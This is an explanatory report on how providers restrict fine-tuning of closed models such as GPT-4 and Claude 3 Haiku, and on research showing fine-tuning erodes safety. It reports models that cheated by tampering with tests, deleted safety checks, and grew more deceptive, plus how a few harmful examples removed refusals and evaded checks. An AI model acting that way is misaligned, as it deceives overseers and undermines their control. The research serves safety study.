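# Tiered and restricted access to fine-tuning of frontier closed models

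## What is fine-tuning of a closed model, and how can a provider limit it?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output text. The developer sets these numbers in a first, very expensive round of training. Fine-tuning adjusts them further so that the model, for instance, writes in a company's house style or sorts insurance claims into the company's own categories.

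OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. Customers can use these closed models only through a service run by the developer or a licensed cloud company. To fine-tune a closed model (train it further), a customer has to send training data to the provider that holds the weights, and the provider does the training. The provider can therefore refuse or set conditions. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune it without permission.

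Many customers never need fine-tuning, because a well-written prompt with a few examples is enough. OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* recommends writing tests and improving the prompt before any training. But a prompt has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a training set can hold far more examples. The customer also pays for a long prompt with every request, whereas a tuned model can work with a short one. Fine-tuning also avoids the need to send confidential examples with each request, and a small, cheap model trained for one task can sometimes replace a large one. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* adds that a tuned model can acquire specialized business knowledge. These are sellers' descriptions of their own product, though the savings from shorter prompts follow directly from how providers charge.

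### What the customer supplies and what the training changes

Providers sell three main methods of fine-tuning. In a 2025 conference talk published by AI Engineer, Ilan Bigio of OpenAI described supervised fine-tuning as imitation, preference fine-tuning as "more like this, less like that", and reinforcement fine-tuning as "learn to figure it out".

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the customer supplies example inputs, each paired with the output the model should give. Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each word of the supplied output. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, has the same minimum, but warns in *Customize a model with fine-tuning* that 10 examples will not noticeably change the model, and recommends hundreds or thousands.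 SFT does not necessarily teach a model how to reach the answers, which matters for reasoning models because they work through a problem at length before answering. Google Cloud explains that supervised fine-tuning of Gemini omits the thinking process, and suggests turning thinking off or down in the tuned model.

Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the customer marks the better answer in each pair. It suits matters of tone and emphasis, where no single answer is correct. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, named after the usual technique, gives an example in which both answers tell the user that San Francisco is not especially cold that day, but only the preferred one includes temperatures. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely relative to the other. A setting called beta, between 0 and 2, controls how closely the new model keeps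 to its earlier behavior, and higher values keep it closer. OpenAI advises customers to run supervised training on some of the preferred answers first.

In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that gives each of the model's answers a numerical score. The customer does not have to write example answers for the model to copy. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeats. In one of the guide's examples, the model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the score depends on whether the model gives the right verdict (yes, no or needs review), and a second AI model scores the explanation for the other half.

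The training also reinforces the chain of thought, the intermediate text a reasoning model writes before its answer, so the customer gains some influence over how the model reasons. However, the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the task, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. If the model can pass by guessing, the training will also reward bad reasoning.

### Adapters

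A provider does not have to change all of a model's weights to fine-tune it. It can leave them fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The most widely used kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. A language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. For one such matrix W, the tuned model uses

W' = W + BA

where W stays as it was and training adjusts only B and A. If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r, the rank, is small. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same size as W, so the two can be added. The saving comes from the count of numbers to train, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as r × (m + n) for the adapter, against m × n for the full matrix.

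An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix holds 67,108,864 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it holds 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144, or about 0.4% as many. The dimensions of today's closed models are not public, so this example is only illustrative. In the original experiments on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed on the training chips by a factor of three, without a loss of quality on the tests used.

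A low-rank change is less flexible because it can alter W in only a few independent directions. Google Cloud customers choose the adapter size, and Google advises in *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* that larger adapters can learn more complex tasks but need more data and time. Microsoft also uses LoRA. Adapters suit providers of closed models because they can keep running the same base model and add a small file for each customer, which is useless to anyone without W.

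### A law firm's fine-tuning job

A hypothetical law firm wants a model to mark unusual clauses in commercial leases. Its lawyers have already annotated 600 leases, and it chooses supervised fine-tuning. The provider in this example follows rules that OpenAI and Microsoft have published for their own services.

The firm first uploads a file with one example per line. The provider stores the file on its servers and can technically inspect every lease in it, so a firm with duties of confidentiality has to consider this before uploading anything. At this stage the provider can reject a file because of its format or size. Microsoft, for example, accepts only files under 512 megabytes.

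The provider then screens the content. OpenAI begins this when the customer starts the job, not at upload. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the file exceeds a set severity, the job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories and is not charged. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Leases would pass easily, but a criminal defense practice could have trouble with its witness statements. Refusals can also be hard to understand. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a dataset for GPT-4.1 as unsafe, although the same data had trained GPT-3.5 without difficulty and OpenAI's own moderation model had flagged none of it. This is one customer's account and does not establish how often this happens.

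Then the provider trains the model on its own machines. The firm picks the base model and a few settings, such as the number of passes over the data, and monitors error and accuracy, but it never handles the weights. The provider decides which models, methods and settings to offer. OpenAI saves a usable version after each pass and keeps the last three, so the firm can go back to an earlier one if the model has started to memorize the leases instead of learning from them. With Microsoft, the firm would also choose between training in its own region and a cheaper tier in which data and weights may move elsewhere.

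The firm and the provider then each test the tuned model. The firm tries it on leases held back from training to see whether it gets the clauses right. The provider tests for harmful behavior and can refuse to deploy the model. OpenAI checks 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content and advice on committing illegal acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and records only whether it may be deployed. OpenAI's 13 categories all concern the content of the model's answers, and none covers honesty or acceptance of human oversight, which developers also try to train in.

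If a model passes, the provider hosts it and does not give the firm a file. OpenAI gives the firm an identifier to put in its requests, and Google gives it an endpoint, which is an address on Google's servers. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the cloud company AWS makes a separate copy of the base model, as it explained in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024). Microsoft charges for hosting by the hour, whether or not anyone uses the model. It removes a deployment that has been idle for 15 days, but the firm can deploy the same model again.

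Every question the firm's lawyers ask passes through the provider's systems, so monitoring is possible for as long as the model is in use. Who does the monitoring depends on who runs the servers. On one type of deployment, Microsoft can screen prompts and outputs for harmful content in real time, and does not share them with the company that made the model. Microsoft also states that its AI platforms have no live connection to the model developers. A law firm may like this, but the developer then depends on the host to notice misuse. The response to misuse can be narrow. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes cutting off a single end user after a clear violation, though this rule concerns GPT-5 models, which OpenAI does not offer for fine-tuning on its own platform.

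Finally, when the provider retires the base model, the tuned version goes with it. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1, along with every customer's fine-tuned version, on January 14, 2027. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, is not among the models OpenAI lists for fine-tuning. The firm would still have its 600 annotated leases, but no model at OpenAI to train on them. Services can retire the same model at different times. In February 2026, Microsoft extended the training of GPT-4o for its current customers and advertised itself on its blog as the only place to do it (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

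### The limits a provider can set

A provider can restrict this process at several points, independently of one another. It can decide:

- which models customers may train. In its list of tunable models, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, the company includes a single Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a version from March 2024.
- which methods they may use. Microsoft offers supervised and preference fine-tuning for GPT-4.1, but only reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5.
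- which customers may start a job. In 2024 OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to developers on all paid tiers. Since May 7, 2026 it has turned away organizations that had never fine-tuned before, and since July 2 also those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- through which channel they must come. In Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, a page from August 2025, the company told developers that its Gemini API no longer had a tunable model, and sent them to its cloud platform, Vertex AI.
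- which data and uses it accepts, through content screening before training and usage rules afterwards.
- where the tuned model may run. In Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, the company allows training at one US and one European location and serves the result from the same side of the Atlantic.

Restricted access can therefore mean very different things for the law firm, depending on which of these limits applies. Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's Bedrock service and GPT-5 on Microsoft's Foundry are both restricted, but in different ways. AWS made Haiku tuning generally available in November 2024, and its *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. An ordinary AWS customer can tune Haiku on its own examples, but the model is small and old, and tuning is offered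 in only one region. GPT-5 is newer and stronger. Microsoft first offered its tuning to chosen customers in a private preview, then in May 2026 moved it to what Microsoft (2026) calls "gated" general availability. A firm that is granted access still cannot train GPT-5 to copy its annotated leases. It has to build a grader that scores the model's own attempts, which is feasible for spotting clauses but much harder for qualities such as the tone of a client letter.

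### Structured access

The AI governance literature has for some years called the general idea behind such arrangements structured access. Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, set it out just as OpenAI was preparing to let customers fine-tune GPT-3. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, begins by observing that a file of weights is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use. Publishing the weights gives away both, and keeping the model secret gives away neither. A developer that runs the model as a service can let customers use it in certain ways without letting them copy or inspect the weights.

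Shevlane argues that releasing only part of the information about a model cannot limit users to good uses. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive answers. Users could not run it at all unless they found replacement code online, and then they could use it without restriction. Published information also cannot be recalled, and recipients can pass it on. By contrast, a service can require a login, watch for misuse, give different customers different levels of access, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

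Shevlane describes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. Fine-tuning fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is a modification that the developer sells. Shevlane proposed that customers could modify the model at arm's length, with the developer vetting each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds.

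One objection is that these limits give a great deal of power to companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane accepts the concern but doubts that open release would fix it, because publishing the weights lets each user do as they like without giving anyone a say in what others do. Shevlane would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules of access. So far, though, the companies themselves have written the limits listed above.

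The harder problem for providers is recognizing a harmful change when a customer proposes one. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) warns that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, because training can weaken a model's safety behavior even when the weights stay on the provider's servers.

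## What can fine-tuning do to a model's safety behavior?

Evidence that fine-tuning weakens a closed model's safety behavior appeared in October 2023, about two months after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning. Safety behavior means the dispositions a developer trains into a model, such as refusing dangerous requests, being honest and accepting human oversight. Most of the research is about refusals, which are the easiest of these to count.

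### Loss of refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was available only through OpenAI's service, and a small chat version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibited, and tested both models on them before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

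| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model, which the researchers kept the same before and after fine-tuning.

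In the harmful rows, the researchers were trying to make the model unsafe. Ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the job cost less than $0.20. The test included none of the training examples, so the model had largely stopped refusing rather than just memorized answers to forbidden questions. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train models to refuse, and Qi and colleagues took the result as a sign that this training changes a model only superficially. A month later, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), who had access to the stronger GPT-4 for a safety test in collaboration with OpenAI, used 340 examples to raise its rate of harmful answers from 6.8% to 94.9% (*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*).

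The benign rows show that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behavior unintentionally. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and the researchers trained on each for a single pass. Safety weakened much less than after harmful training, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of answer to almost a third of the test instructions after training on Alpaca. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget part of its earlier training as it learns something new, or that data rewarding only helpfulness may pull it away from caution. With Llama 2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Safety also weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, a difference hidden by an average over all 11.

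The benign rows are the relevant ones for a customer with no harmful intent, such as the law firm with its 600 leases. They may overstate the firm's risk, since Alpaca and Dolly cover requests of every kind and the firm is training on one narrow task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a later estimate that benign fine-tuning raises harmful answers by about 6.5% in models of the standard design. It also reports some decline in its own experiments after models were trained on good code.

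Exact figures deserve some caution. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 versions of two base models and found that safety scores do not stay stable when only the random seed or the number of passes changes. A difference of a few points between two benign datasets might well be noise, but a rise from 1.8% to 88.8% is far too large to be explained that way.

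### Emergent misalignment

The tests described so far all used harmful requests. In a 2025 preprint, published in Nature in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a fine-tuned model can also give malicious answers to innocent questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their training set as 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. After training on it, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Examples in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) include advice to users to electrocute themselves, violence as a way to make quick money, and support for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after training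 on a narrow task.

How often the tuned GPT-4o gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the rate was about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for bringing out interesting behavior. The fairer estimate is 6%, from 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. One learned from secure code and did not become misaligned, so training on code was not the cause. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) note in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that training another on insecure code written for educational purposes did not cause broad misalignment either. This second comparison is more informative because the educational code was also insecure. It suggests that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind the answers, which is malicious when they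 slip a flaw into someone's program but not when they show a student what a flaw looks like.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that a model can become more misaligned on open-ended questions while still refusing direct harmful requests. A test that counts only refusals could therefore miss the problem.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds, and counted only the difference between the two versions as emergent misalignment. Their test asks the model to complete sentences that don't steer it toward any particular answer. Given a sentence about a person who had been betrayed, the DeepSeek-V3.1 version trained on secure code wrote about ending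 the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the betrayer down with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both seeds.

Bad code seems to be a fairly weak trigger for misalignment. When the same researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned. Part of that result is less surprising, because questions about harm and safety are close to what the models learned from the medical data.

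### OpenAI's explanation

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI first showed that the effect does not depend on code. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every incorrect dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while the correct versions did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, in this case 2.1 million of them. Each feature is a direction in that activity and tends to correspond to a recognizable kind of text. They measured how active each feature was before and after the bad training and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then added each of these to the original model's activity, or subtracted it from a misaligned model's, and checked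 how the answers changed.

Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The most powerful one, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining data. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, while weakening it suppressed the malice in fine-tuned models. Since the intervention works in both directions, the feature probably helps cause the behavior.

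Wang and colleagues propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a character who gives them, because this is an easy way to make wrong answers more likely. On this account, the character's other habits then show up on unrelated questions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, later found similar features in four open models. By strengthening single features they reached misalignment rates of up to 62%, and they traced the features to web pages with stories about villains and domination. Domingues and colleagues count several competing explanations and observe that each rests on a different mix of models and data, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

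The effect also appears under reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded wrong answers, and it became misaligned in several fields. A score carries far less information than a written answer, which suggests that the bad character was already available in the model. In some cases the chain of thought mentioned such a character, for example a "bad boy" persona. A version of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the normal one, whereas safety training had made no clear difference in the supervised experiments on GPT-4o. Existing safety training may therefore offer some protection under reinforcement learning, though the normal model also became misaligned.

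A few mistakes in a customer's data are unlikely to cause any of this. In mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment became visible when about a quarter of the health advice or about three quarters of the code was bad. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on faulty material that people had written, including vulnerable code and poor math solutions. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, less than 1% of the answers were misaligned. If the law firm's lawyers mislabeled some clauses, the model would mark clauses less accurately but probably wouldn't become misaligned.

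Further fine-tuning can quickly repair a misaligned model. When the researchers continued training the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, though, some bad behaviors remained slightly above their original levels. The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

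Other work is less encouraging about repair. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that further training on benign data only partly restored a model that handles images. In one example, its misalignment score fell from 95 to 55. Domingues and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that some remedies hide the misalignment, so that a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when the context contains certain cues. And a customer will attempt a repair only after noticing a problem.

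### Do larger models lose more?

Zhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed GPT-4's refusals about as thoroughly as it had removed those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They had considered it possible that GPT-4, as the more capable model, would retain its safety training better. The comparison is loose because a different team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a different training set and different tests.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment was more severe in larger models. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.90 after fine-tuning on medical advice, and the effect was consistent only in models above roughly 200 billion parameters. (OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, so the calculation uses an outside estimate.) Models that behaved better before fine-tuning also deteriorated more, even after correcting for size, but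 they note that this second pattern may only show that some models react more strongly to any fine-tuning.

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and saw no clear link between a model's size and how much it changed. Ministral-3-14B changed most, followed by Llama-3.3-70B, while the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models changed by almost the same amount. These results are compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation, which depends mostly on models above 200 billion parameters, because Domingues and colleagues tested nothing larger than 70 billion.

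The newest of the eight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. Better safety training could be the reason, but at least for Qwen there is another possible explanation. Its design differs from that of the others, and the adapter left a large part of the network untouched, so fine-tuning may have been less able to change its behavior.

On present evidence, it would be unwise to rely on capability for protection, and the risk of emergent misalignment may well be higher for very large models. However, size is only a rough proxy for capability, and the closed models in all these experiments, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, are much older than the best models OpenAI sells in late 2026.

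### How far provider safeguards help

Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that screening the training data is not enough on its own, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) repeats the warning for datasets with nothing harmful in them. Providers can also intervene in the training itself and test the fine-tuned model.

One option is to mix examples of proper refusals into every customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 such examples to 100 harmful ones for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, the rate fell less, from 31.8% to about 20%, and adding more refusal examples did not lower it further. The model did not return to its original harmfulness rate in either case.

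The length and speed of training also affect how misaligned a model becomes. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models became misaligned after mastering, on average, 93% of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI's customers cannot easily do the same, because the misalignment in these experiments arose within the first pass over the data, before the service saves a version. The researchers instead trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and barely reduced task performance. Such measures help well-meaning customers avoid side effects but do little to stop a customer who wants a harmful model and would choose settings that produce one.

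Tests of the finished model can stop some of these cases. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which OpenAI's check disabled harmful versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which had no such check at the time, remained available with moderately harmful behavior. But a version of GPT-4o that had learned strong political bias passed the check. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations in addition to its checks in 13 categories.

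Egler and colleagues built a more thorough check using an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, with access to the training data and to the model before and after training. The agent could read examples, query both models and run tests based on what it found, and then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tried it on eight harmful fine-tunes of OpenAI models, all of which had passed OpenAI's existing defenses, and on five benign ones. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful cases.

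That is an improvement over checks that had caught none of the eight, but an attacker would still succeed nearly half the time. The 1% false-alarm rate is imprecise because it reflects a single false alarm in 100 audits of only five benign models. A provider with many thousands of honest customers would need a much more precise estimate. Accidental damage remained the hardest to judge. The agent gave some benign models high scores, occasionally with good reason, because their refusals had weakened slightly. Whether a provider should block a paying customer's model for that is partly a commercial question.

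### Honesty and acceptance of oversight

Qi et al. and Zhan et al. measured whether a model answers requests it should refuse. Tests for emergent misalignment mostly check for malicious answers to open-ended questions. Developers also want a model to tell the truth about its own work and leave human controls in place, but there is much less evidence about how fine-tuning affects these behaviors.

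There is reasonably good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model less honest. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, GPT-4o did worse on every test after training on insecure code. Deception rose the most, by 23.1 percentage points. Results worsened by 19.5 points on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and by 13.4 points on their general misalignment test. In the open models, truthfulness and general alignment often did not worsen together. Fifteen combinations of model and seed showed damage to one or the other, and only five showed damage to both.

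Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviors separately, with 3,202 test items. Because models differ in how often they misbehave to begin with, they express each change as a share of the room that was left for things to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Deception rose in all eight models, though negligibly in Qwen3.8-27B, and it was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.425 for deception. If a model had deceived in 50% of cases before training, that score would mean 71% afterwards. Average refusal rates changed little, falling by at most 6.3 percentage points and rising slightly in some models, so measuring refusals alone would have missed the increase in deception.

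These numbers have weaknesses. The models deceived in 46% to 70% of the test cases even before the training, which suggests a broad definition of deception. Other AI models did the scoring. A model can also give a wrong answer because it has lost knowledge, not because it has become less honest. Domingues and colleagues tested general ability separately and do not think lost knowledge explains the results, but they cannot rule it out.

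There is less evidence on oversight. The most direct evidence is in an appendix to Wang and colleagues' study. It covers two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the automated tests of their code. One was a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of cheating. The other was an o3-mini family model that learned to cheat on its own during reinforcement learning, with a grader that did not detect the cheating. By the end of training, it cheated about 80% of the time. The researchers compared each model with a similar one that had not learned to cheat.

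Both cheating models scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Wang and colleagues then gave them situations in which they could remove a safety control to do better at an assigned goal, such as by deleting safety checks to make a system run faster. Both did so substantially more often than the comparison models. They were also more likely to state answers confidently when they lacked the tool needed to find them. Sabotage of oversight increased during training in the o3-mini cheating model and decreased in its honest counterpart. OpenAI's team calls these studies preliminary, and they cover two models.

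Better tests now exist, such as *ShutdownMod* (2026), which takes recordings of AI agents at work, inserts a request to shut down at different points, and records how the agent responds. Running this test before and after fine-tuning would directly measure whether the training had made a model less likely to comply with a shutdown request.

Until such results exist, refusal counts are a poor guide to other safety behavior. OpenAI's internal "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Some were grave, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but they came from a few narrow areas, and the model was not malicious in general. So a model can lose its refusals without becoming broadly misaligned. The cheating models show that a model can also become less honest and more hostile to oversight without the change showing up on a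 general test. The refusal studies do show that a small amount of training can undo a disposition well beyond the examples in the data. Results on open models support extending that conclusion to honesty. Extending it to oversight is a reasonable suspicion based on two models. A tuned model that lied about its work or disabled a safety control, but still refused requests such as how to shoplift, could pass the content checks at OpenAI and Microsoft.

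## How did OpenAI open GPT-4-class models to fine-tuning?

OpenAI sold fine-tuning for about two years before it offered a model with much safety behavior that fine-tuning could remove. In mid-2021 it opened a test version of fine-tuning to every customer of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Customers could train Ada, Babbage and Curie, the smaller versions of GPT-3, without asking for access. For Davinci, the largest, they had to fill in a form, according to OpenAI's forum notice *Fine-tuning Beta Release*. In the same thread, OpenAI asked customers to get in touch before they put a tuned model into production, so that it could discuss any safety questions and collect feedback.

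On December 14, 2021, OpenAI announced in *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* that all API customers could fine-tune GPT-3. Customers could start training with one command and use the tuned model as soon as training finished. OpenAI mentioned no safety measures, which was less careless than it would have been for a model trained to refuse requests. These GPT-3 models were base models, which continue whatever text they receive, so they had no trained refusals for fine-tuning to remove, though it could still produce a model that wrote harmful text.

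### GPT-3.5 Turbo

In July 2023 OpenAI gave all paying API customers access to GPT-4 and announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it was "working on safely enabling" fine-tuning for GPT-4 and the cheaper chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also announced that it would shut down the old GPT-3 models on January 4, 2024, including the versions customers had fine-tuned. It promised these customers priority access to fine-tuning for the two newer models.

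OpenAI first opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, in August 2023, after a private test. It charged $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each pass over the training file, so three passes over a 100,000-token file cost $2.40. Three passes over the law firm's 600 annotated leases would have cost $43.20 if each lease came to 3,000 tokens. Any developer could start a job, and almost all could afford it.

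This time OpenAI did announce a safeguard. According to *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, OpenAI screened all training data for unsafe content "to preserve the default model's safety features". It used the Moderation API, its automatic classifier for harmful text, and a GPT-4-powered system. This screening can work only if the data that makes a model unsafe looks harmful and the screen catches it. Both assumptions were in doubt by October, when Qi and colleagues reported that harmful and benign data alike had weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety features. Stanford HAI notes that they used the public fine-tuning API.

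OpenAI promised in its GPT-3.5 announcement to open GPT-4 to fine-tuning that fall. It repeated the promise when it named Scale, a company that helps businesses prepare training data, as a preferred partner for fine-tuning.

### The GPT-4 experimental access program

What arrived on November 6, 2023, was much narrower. In OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), the company said it was creating an "experimental access program" for GPT-4 fine-tuning. Developers who were actively fine-tuning GPT-3.5 would at some point see an option to apply in their fine-tuning console, the web page on which they manage training jobs. Everyone else had no way in. (On the same day OpenAI launched Custom Models, a far more expensive program in which its own researchers train a version of GPT-4 for a selected organization.)

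Customers applied through a short form, and one of them copied its introduction into *Any idea when gpt-4 fine tuning will be released for everyone?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI asked applicants to describe their intended use so that it could "better tailor the product" to their needs, and promised to notify them when the product was ready for wider use. Other posts in the thread mostly fit the published rule. One customer with a history of fine-tuning had a button for requesting access, which led to the form and then a wait, while another who had only just started did not have the button. In a second thread, *Fine-tuning API 'gpt-4-0613' not existed*, a customer who still lacked access complained that almost ten months had passed and asked what eligibility was based on. OpenAI had not explained in its announcement how it would choose among applicants.

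Under the eligibility rule, a record of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 showed that a customer had some experience and a real use for the service, and OpenAI had already promised priority to earlier fine-tuning customers. The record showed very little about what the customer wanted to do with a stronger model, so the rule was not a safety measure, though it is easy to mistake for one. The form could have helped OpenAI turn away suspicious applicants, but OpenAI said its purpose was product development.

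According to OpenAI, preliminary results indicated that GPT-4 needed more work than GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning brought meaningful improvements over the base model, whereas the gains with GPT-3.5 had been substantial. Supersimple, a data analysis company with early access, fine-tuned both models on tens of millions of tokens to turn users' questions into its own query language. The Decoder's *Supersimple fine-tunes GPT-4 and sees diminishing returns in performance leaps* reports that the company made considerable progress with GPT-4 but found the results somewhat underwhelming. This agrees with OpenAI's findings, though it comes from one customer with one task.

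OpenAI said almost nothing about the program's safety, mentioning it only when it said developers would get the option to apply "as quality and safety for GPT-4 fine-tuning improves". It described no safety problem, no test and no standard that the tuned model would have to meet. OpenAI certainly knew there was a safety question to study, since Zhan and colleagues, who worked with OpenAI, reported that same month that fine-tuning could remove most of GPT-4's refusals. Results like this may plausibly have kept the program small, and the timing fits, but OpenAI did not publicly link the two.

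Price was a further limit. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* lists GPT-4 training at $90 per million tokens, more than 11 times the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The law firm's job would have cost only $486, but a company with Supersimple's volume of data would have paid $2,700 for every ten million tokens over three passes. Running the tuned model cost $45 per million tokens of input and $90 per million of output, 15 times as much as a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo after the price cuts of November 2023. With gains this modest, many customers would have had little reason to pay, even if OpenAI had given them access.

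### GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, in May 2024 and at first offered it for fine-tuning through the same experimental program, at $45 per million training tokens. GPT-4o mini, its small version, was the first model of this generation that customers could fine-tune without applying. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates that access to July 23, 2024.

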